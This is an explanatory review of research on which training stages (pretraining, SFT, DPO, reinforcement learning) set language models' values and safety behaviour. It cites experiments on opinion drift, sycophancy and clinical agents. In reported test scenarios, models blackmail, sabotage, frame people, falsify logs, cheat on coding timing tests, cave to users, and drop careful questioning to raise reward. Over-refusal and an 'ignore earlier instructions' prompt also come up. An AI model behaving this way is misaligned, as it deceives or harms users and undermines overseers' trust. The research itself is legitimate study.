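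GRPO's gradients, which set the direction and strength of each update, were much larger in the model trained for 32 epochs, whereas Aphale and Liu's account would suggest gradients close to zero. Yet that model's weights changed less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, the term Dohare and colleagues used for their simulated ant.

Undoing part of the SFT helped. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of the overtrained model with those of the base model, then reset a small set of units to their base values. This lowered the score before GRPO from 10.0 to 5.4 but raised the final score to 17.5. Averaging alone raised the final score to 17.0. A model closer to the base could therefore learn more, even though it started with a lower score.

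The same treatment raised the final score of the model trained for only two epochs from 14.1 to 16.3 on unfamiliar subjects, but lowered its mathematics score from 20.0 to 18.9. Liu and colleagues tested only reasoning and tool use, but if manners and opinions become rigid in the same way as mathematical habits, long SFT could make both good and bad ones harder to change with later rewards.

### What decides the outcome

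The starting success rate probably explains why some base models benefit from SFT and others don't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 base models on logic puzzles, using correct answers from Qwen3-8B as demonstrations. They then ran GRPO on a different collection of puzzles:

| Base model | GRPO without SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Reweighted SFT (PEAR), then GRPO |
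|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

Qwen3-4B-Base often did better without SFT in Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but on these puzzles, skipping SFT lowered its score by more than 40 percentage points. The model was probably much better prepared for mathematics, so GRPO had more correct answers to reinforce there. SFT also gave the model about 100,000 correct solutions to learn from, so the gap reflects extra instruction as well as a better starting point.

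Sometimes a very small amount of SFT is enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.0% accuracy, while GRPO after SFT on just eight examples reached 69.3%. The examples showed the form of an answer but their content was corrupted, so they probably helped by teaching the format.

Even when two models start with similar scores, the variety left in their outputs can affect how much they gain from reinforcement learning. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning on health questions, with answers scored against a list of criteria. Qwen2.5-3B scored similarly after either method, but after SFT it had much lower entropy and gained less from reinforcement learning. Across the experiments, training collapsed more often after SFT. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive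 Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed SFT to keep more variety, which raised the average score after GRPO from 53.7% to 58.7%.

Variety helps only among answers that have a reasonable chance of being right. High entropy is not a goal in itself, as the label-smoothing result showed, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks.

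The match between the demonstrations and the model affects how much of that variety is useful. A demonstration may begin with a step that helps only if the writer continues in a particular way. If the model would rarely continue that way, copying the first step can lead it to start answers it can't complete well. PEAR, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives such steps less weight during SFT. In its simplest form, if the rest of a demonstration has a probability of 0.72 under the model that wrote it but 0.09 under the model being trained, the current token counts one-eighth as much.

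PEAR improved the final result in every row of the table. In separate mathematics tests, the gain was largest for a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek's outputs. Its average score after GRPO was 14% with ordinary SFT and 39% with PEAR. Zhang and colleagues attribute this large gain to an especially poor match between that model and the new demonstrations. Reinforcement learning straight from a base model avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own answers.

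## Measurements of which training stage sets a model's values

Researchers trace a model's opinions to stages of training by asking it the same value-laden questions before and after each stage and attributing each change to the stage in which it happened. This method, called stage attribution, complements scores on mathematics and code, which show when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps or harms later training but not where opinions come from. In the broadest of these measurements, most of the change in opinions and safety behaviour happens during SFT. However, some traits appear only during preference training, and others come largely from pretraining.

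The method identifies the stage that moved a value, but other stages might have been able to move it too. Suppose a base model supports a carbon tax in 30% of its answers, and the SFT data and the preference data would each raise this to 60% on their own. If SFT comes first, the method attributes all 30 points to SFT and none to preference training, even though preference training alone would have produced the same increase. Preference training that changes little after SFT might therefore change much more if SFT were skipped.

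### Opinions before and after SFT

The most detailed study of this kind is *Value Drifts*, which Mehar Bhatia and colleagues first posted in October 2025. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its ratings on 92% of a sample of 100.

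A model's value on topic *T* is the average of these estimates, with one number for each stance *s*:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]$$

Here 𝒳_T is the set of questions on the topic. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers from the start of a training stage to its end:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

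Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the measured value comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If support for immigration rises from 30% to a peak of 50% during a 1,000-step stage, and comes within the interval around that peak at step 200, the drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.2.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on one of two datasets. The models were Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

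The same base model expressed different opinions depending on the dataset. WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. The WildChat change had a drift time of 0.09, roughly when the researchers saved their first checkpoint, so they could not observe most of the shift as it happened.

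Developers chose the datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the datasets also had similar leanings. Among the examples most relevant to the questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

### How small the later changes were

The researchers then trained their SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer, by a fixed margin.

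Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training causes minimal value drift or none. Their main table of results for UltraFeedback gives a less tidy picture:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
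| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 that the researchers cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca, though that figure is for immigration. On immigration, SimPO lowered neutrality by 0.17. If that run started from the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B, as the surrounding text suggests, SimPO undid nearly half of the 0.38 that SFT had added to neutrality. SFT still produced the largest change, but the later changes are too large to call "minimal".

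All three algorithms also made the model less neutral on all three topics, possibly because training on UltraFeedback made it less likely to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that DPO on UltraFeedback cut refusals of harmful requests by 24 to 32 percentage points in small OLMo models. Preference training can change how often a model refuses even if it leaves most opinions unchanged.

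### Why ordinary preferences say little about values

*Value Drifts* attributes the modest changes to a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually express much the same values. The researchers estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed, then measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the preferred answer is 80% likely to be supportive, 15% neutral and 5% opposed, and the rejected one 75%, 20% and 5%, the distance is 0.07. If one answer is clearly supportive and the other clearly opposed, the distance is 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets were near the low end and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

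When both answers in a preference pair express the same opinion, that opinion largely cancels out of the DPO loss, as a shared stop marker does. SFT reinforces the opinion along with the rest of the demonstration.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one set of runs the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other set the labels were reversed. The table shows how much the share of the rewarded stance changed in the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B:

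| Topic | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO can override what SFT taught. The paper says DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favoured and moves the model only partway towards others. That description fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where DPO raised the share of answers opposing abortion by 0.90, mostly by replacing neutral answers.

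SimPO moved the model towards support but hardly ever towards opposition. When the data rewarded opposition, the opposing share rose by no more than 0.04 on any of the 11 topics. On several topics, the model became less supportive and more neutral instead.

DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO, which weakens the comparison between the algorithms. The researchers attribute the differences to the algorithms' objectives, but some of DPO's larger effect could come from larger training updates.

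### When PPO did change a model's opinions

According to the main text, PPO largely preserves the values from SFT because of its KL penalty. The model did stay closer to its starting opinions when the penalty was stronger. But the appendix results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca don't fit this account. When the data rewarded opposition, PPO raised the share of opposing responses on all 11 topics, by 0.16 to 0.54. On eight of them, it moved the model more than DPO did.

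The paper reports drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B that are identical to the last decimal, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error. But one of the models presumably did change this much.

Coverage could explain why the choice of SFT data mattered, since PPO can't easily teach a stance that the model almost never takes. When the preference data rewarded support, DPO reduced the Alpaca model's opposition on immigration, climate action and abortion by 13 to 17 percentage points. It reduced the WildChat model's opposition by at most 2 points, probably because that model had little to begin with. PPO therefore had more opposing answers to reinforce in the Alpaca model. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it matches the earlier result that a reward amplifies behaviours the model already shows.

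A base model's answers may be more varied than an SFT model's, which would give PPO more stances to select from. But they may also be too disorganised for a reward model to detect their stance.

### Why DPO keeps an opinion that SFT would erase

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They used multiple-choice survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, then scored the model by how often it gave each group's answer. A score of 0.5 means it agreed with both equally often.

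In one experiment, they gave 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings through SFT, with scores for agreement with Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on data with varying mixtures of opinion:

- A second round of SFT brought every copy back to 0.5 when the new data was close to balanced.
- DPO on balanced data left each copy near its original leaning. Bringing a strongly partisan copy back to 0.5 took data with a clear majority of opinions from the other party.
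- On paths that included GRPO, some copies never returned to 0.5, whatever the mixture.

The difference between SFT and DPO follows from their objectives. Suppose a fraction *p* of comparisons favours opinion A over opinion B. Ideal training would then give

$$\text{SFT: } \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

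With balanced data, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1. A model that starts out choosing A 90% of the time falls to 50% under SFT and stays at 90% under DPO. If a copy always gives the same answer, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

This suggests that a base model trained directly with DPO would keep its pretrained leanings on any question where the preferences are evenly split. The experiment can't confirm this because all of its training paths begin with SFT, which teaches the model to reply with an option number. Liu and colleagues also chose not to score the base models' opinions before training.

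Two models with the same final opinions may differ in how easily a prompt can change their answers. In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two training stages, those that had been neutral after the first SFT stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats. Those that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched on 14%, and those that had first leaned Republican switched on 2%. Models that had clearly leaned toward either party after the first stage were thus more resistant to the prompt than those that had been neutral.

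### Gemini with and without its later training

The studies of opinions used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update that its interpretability team had posted by mid-June 2026, covers frontier models. The team took the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the production models, which also had reinforcement learning.

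The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on a range of tests. One set measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. Another presented dilemmas and recorded whether the model made the wrong choice and whether it seemed to realise it was being tested. In a coding task, the model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit, and an automatic rater checked for cheating. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

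They conclude that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and warn against assuming the same of other model families or of future Geminis. Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- The comparison has no score for the pretrained model alone. It can't show how much of the result comes from SFT and how much was already there.
- Gemini's later training may simply have been weak on safety. One commenter suggested that the post-training team might be bad at safety reinforcement learning.
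- The tests may miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes.
- "SFT" could cover more than imitating ordinary example answers. One reader asked whether it included training a model to copy its own behaviour under a special system prompt, and another whether the data and settings matched those used for the production models.

The second objection matters most for skipping SFT. If later training added little because nobody designed it to do more, a developer who skipped SFT could put more safety training into the later stages and get a different result. The first objection can be partly answered from the team's next update.

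Two other studies of intermediate checkpoints broadly agree with the Gemini result. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how OLMo 3 models choose between risky options and found no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that SFT may be the main source of the difference between the chat and reasoning versions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd habits that Tülu 3 learned from its SFT data. Later training strengthened some and weakened others in no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

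### Where the SFT answers come from

On 14 June 2026, a few days after the Gemini comparison, the same Google DeepMind team published *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. It traced three traits that Gemini 3 Flash showed after SFT: blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, doubting that the year was 2026, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly said it was wrong.

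The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, changing only which models wrote the answers. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both largely went away with the dataset's original answers, which other models had written, and answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results. Pretraining alone therefore didn't determine these two traits, which depended largely on the model that wrote the demonstrations.

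Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on who wrote the answers. Pretraining also seemed to affect it, because after SFT on the same OLMo data, the OLMo base model showed much less of it than the Gemini base model.

Deleting suspicious examples had surprisingly little effect. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed most of the date confusion, but deleting the prompts removed almost none of it. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 5% of prompts that involved role play. The model seems to pick up traits from the remaining answers unless the data includes examples of a different behaviour.

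These results make it harder to attribute a model's values to SFT alone. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was a finished model, so its answers could carry habits it had learned through reinforcement learning. A student may therefore acquire through SFT a trait that reinforcement learning first produced in its teacher. Skipping SFT would prevent this transfer of both good and bad traits.

### Traits that appear during preference training

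*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a clear exception to SFT's dominance in setting a model's values. In its test, a user describes one harmless task and one harmful task and says a coin flip will decide which to request. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal probability, but many finished assistants give more probability to whichever result leads to the harmless task. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B gives that result about 83% of the probability.

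OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed almost no such preference as a base model or after SFT, but developed it at the DPO stage. The related Think model, which is trained to reason at length, went through the same kinds of stage and never developed it. The Instruct model's preference pairs compared answers in conversation, while the Think model's compared a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. Nguyen therefore suggests that preferences about an assistant's conduct produced the effect, and that DPO on other data would not.

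Predicting a user's coin flip is an indirect measure of a model's values, but the harmful tasks that six models were most reluctant to choose when asked directly also tended to skew their predictions most.

The second exception challenges the value-gap explanation itself. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed near 32% through reinforcement learning. Yet the preference data contained no obvious examples of this behavior. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those, both the preferred and rejected answers did as the user asked.

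The cause appears to be a difference in sycophancy between the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student tended to become.

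SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. DPO evidently exaggerated the contrast between the teachers, while SFT copied only one of them. KTO and ORPO, which some developers use to avoid a separate SFT stage, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

Preference training can therefore change a model's values even when the paired answers differ little in the values they express. Two answers can look equally neutral to a judge and still differ consistently in ways that a model learns from. But the effect depends on the teachers. In the official Tülu 3 models, which were trained on preferred answers from a varied pool, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. Blank and colleagues started all their training runs from SFT models.

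### The part that pretraining plays

The effect of pretraining is hard to measure because a base model may not answer the question it is asked. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, got around this by asking for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, in a simple question-and-answer format. They called a model biased on a question if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They then put the question in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the answer stayed the same.

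| OLMo-3-7B stage | Biased questions | Bias survives the new settings | Bias depends on the wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Later stages made the model much more repetitive, but biases that persisted across settings were nearly as common after pretraining as at the end of training. After SFT, the most persistent biases matched the base model's most common answer 62% of the time, while the least persistent matched it only 21% of the time. Biases such as a preference for monarch butterflies aren't moral values. But if values follow the same pattern, a questionnaire with fixed wording would overstate SFT's effect, because it would count many habits that disappear when the question is reworded.

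Lu and colleagues found that pretraining data affected a model's refusals after DPO, even though scores after SFT hadn't shown the effect. They took one partly pretrained OLMo model and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After identical SFT, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. When both then went through the same DPO, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web version and 24 in the safety version.

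Attributing each change in behavior to the stage where it appeared would show that SFT taught the refusals and DPO removed them, but would miss that safety text in pretraining determined how many were lost. This effect depended on the safety text coming last in pretraining, and it nearly disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of the training data. The Gemini comparison has the same problem, since models that score alike on safety tests may still respond differently to further training.

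### The missing comparison

Every preference-training run in *Value Drifts*, including those in its appendices, starts from an SFT model. So does every training path that Liu and colleagues tested, and the Gemini team never left out SFT in its comparisons. These studies show that SFT, when present, accounts for much of the visible change in a model's values. None of them measured how preference training changes a base model's values when SFT is skipped.

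The effect of skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably depends on the training method used instead. With DPO, a base model might largely keep its pretrained opinion when both answers in a preference pair express the same opinion. KTO and ORPO include a kind of imitation, so they could pass on the opinions of the people who wrote the answers, much as SFT does. In online reinforcement learning, the model's opinions would depend on which opinions the base model samples and which ones the reward model scores highly.

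Bhatia and colleagues could test whether skipping SFT changes a model's values by running the same preference training directly on the base models. They already have the base models, the preference data, the 550 questions and the results with SFT. GPT-4o is instructed to count an answer that avoids taking a stance as neutral, so they would also need to separate rambling answers from balanced ones.

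## Tests of whether values and safe behaviour survive later training

A model that behaves well after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may stop doing so during the reinforcement learning that follows. If later training erases what SFT taught, developers who skip SFT lose little in terms of the model's values. They lose more if the effects of SFT last, though any bad habits learned from poor demonstrations would then last too.

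A model can retain what it learned by imitation through a good deal of later training, especially when the training text explains why an action is right. But what it learned may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, and rewards that favour other behaviour can weaken it. It isn't clear that values taught by reward are more durable. Reward-based safety training does better than imitation on several safety tests, but reinforcement learning can also produce a model whose honesty depends on what it expects its grader to reward. None of these experiments includes a model that skipped SFT altogether, although some omit it for a particular task or for safety.

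### Values learned from documents about AI

Imitation can shape a model's values before SFT begins. Pretraining on documents about AI uses the same next-token loss as SFT, but the documents describe how an AI behaves instead of demonstrating it in conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on text that differed in its AI content. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

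The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
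|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a model with no strong preference. The 9% score shows a clear preference for the good action, and this preference carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

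All four models then went through the same SFT on about 2 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, with safety examples in both stages. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on bad examples also chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for later training to target.

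Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well and used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer who wanted to skip SFT might therefore be able to teach some values late in pretraining instead. But Tice and colleagues did not test any finished model that had skipped SFT, and none of their models went through reinforcement learning.

### What lasted through reinforcement learning

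OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of the same documents with much heavier training. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses selected data. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and verifiable-reward RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

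The effect of the documents depended on how closely the test resembled them:

- On the two-option scenarios from the earlier study, the copies still ranked in the expected order after reinforcement learning, with the good examples best and the bad examples worst. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier study.
- On seven chat tests, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the copy without them. On five tests, they also scored about the same as each other. The good examples gave better results on a blackmail scenario, while the bad ones gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being.
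- On agent tasks, which offered chances to falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The chat results suggest that the model didn't retain the values in the documents. If it had, the good and bad examples should have pushed it in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of example may have made alignment failures a more prominent subject in the model, which helped it learn better behaviour during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning continued, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

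Every copy of the model had SFT, so the experiment can't show whether SFT helped preserve the documents' effect or weakened it. It does show that the effect can persist on familiar questions after heavy reinforcement learning, while the documents make no measurable difference, on average, to how the model acts as an agent.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic had more success in getting lessons to carry over to agent tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further SFT on different kinds of data, then measured how often it took the unethical action:

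| Further training | Amount of data | Unethical actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in very similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

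The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. However, it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

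Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to explanations of why an action is right. The evidence fits, but most of the advice data's benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasoning behind it, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the explanations.

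They also report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that values taught by reward are inherently firmer. How well a lesson generalizes may depend more on its content than on whether the model learns it from examples or rewards.

Training on documents also helped. In experiments that started from a base model, training on texts about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chat SFT, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. This result is better than OpenAI's, possibly because many of the documents described the character the model would later play. Anthropic's usual reinforcement learning also rewards harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's experiment left out safety training. If the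 Anthropic test included those rewards, they may have maintained the effect.

Safety training can also depend on a persona. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining to expect from an AI, including AIs in science fiction. Without SFT, a model might do this more often, unless preference training or rewards covered the same situations. The experiments described here don't test this, because all of them used SFT.

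### How a rising reward wore away careful behaviour

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) found one case where SFT made a model more careful with high-risk patients and reinforcement learning then undid the improvement. They started with MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google that was already instruction-tuned. In one simulated task, the model had to decide whether to renew a prescription. It could first ask about side effects or kidney function, for example, and the simulator answered from a patient record hidden from the model.

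The reward was the value of the final decision minus 0.03 for each question. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earned 0.81. The researchers gave the model SFT on 800 example dialogues, then ran GRPO with this reward:

| Stage | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
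| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

SFT taught the model to ask more questions, which helped high-risk patients but wasted effort on the rest. During GRPO, the model learned to ask fewer questions because that was the easiest way to increase its reward. GRPO left it worse with high-risk patients than it had been before SFT.

The overall average reward rose despite the decline for high-risk patients because they made up only 7 of the 60 test patients. The figures imply that GRPO raised the average reward for the other 53 from about 0.33 to 0.48, which added 0.13 to the overall average. The decline for high-risk patients subtracted only 0.02. Geodesic's toy model of cheating shows the same kind of shift towards whatever gets more reward.

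Seven patients and a single training run are not enough to estimate the size of the effect. A second task, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, offers a limited comparison because the model had no SFT on it. Over three runs of GRPO straight from the starting model, the average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while the reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Only two test patients were high-risk. Still, careful behaviour declined both with and without SFT on the task, which suggests that the reward is the problem. The starting model was an instruct model, so it had already been through some SFT.

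Murphy and Saenz also tried giving extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient. In the prescription task, this delayed the damage but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the reward for high-risk patients was 0.205 with the extra credit and −0.007 without it. By the end of training, the reward with extra credit had fallen to 0.043.

Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for a gap in the demonstrations. When the researchers removed every high-risk patient from the SFT data for the diagnosis task, the model never chose emergency treatment in the sampled attempts, so reinforcement learning could not reward that choice. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. GRPO with the extra credit then raised its average reward for high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092. But the share of these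 patients with at least one near-optimal result in twelve attempts fell from 100% to 14%. GRPO made the worst mistakes less common but did not teach the model the right procedure.

Skipping SFT would avoid gaps in the demonstrations, but any gaps in the starting model's behaviour would remain. With or without SFT, developers need to measure rare, serious cases separately from the average.

### Safety training with demonstrations or rewards

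The reward in the medical tasks discouraged caution. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) instead compares SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards safe behaviour directly. The SFT runs used STAR-1, which contains about 1,000 harmful requests and similar prompts, paired with safe reasoning and answers. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same prompts, but the model wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them.

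AttaQ, one of the safety tests, scores how harmless a model's answers to hostile questions are. AIR-Bench measures how often it refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. Higher scores are better on both:

| Starting model | Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
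| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning did better in every column, but the gap on AttaQ was small. The choice of demonstrations mattered much more. SFT on another safety dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. SFT on STAR-1, whose answers came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 but raised an unrelated IBM model's score by only 0.02. The IBM model started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but it still ended with a lower score than the other model.

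The main results don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the gain on AIR-Bench could come from excessive caution. Jia and colleagues also didn't test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their reinforcement-learning runs skipped only the safety SFT, since both starting models had already been through SFT. DeepSeek had made the 7B model by training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers.

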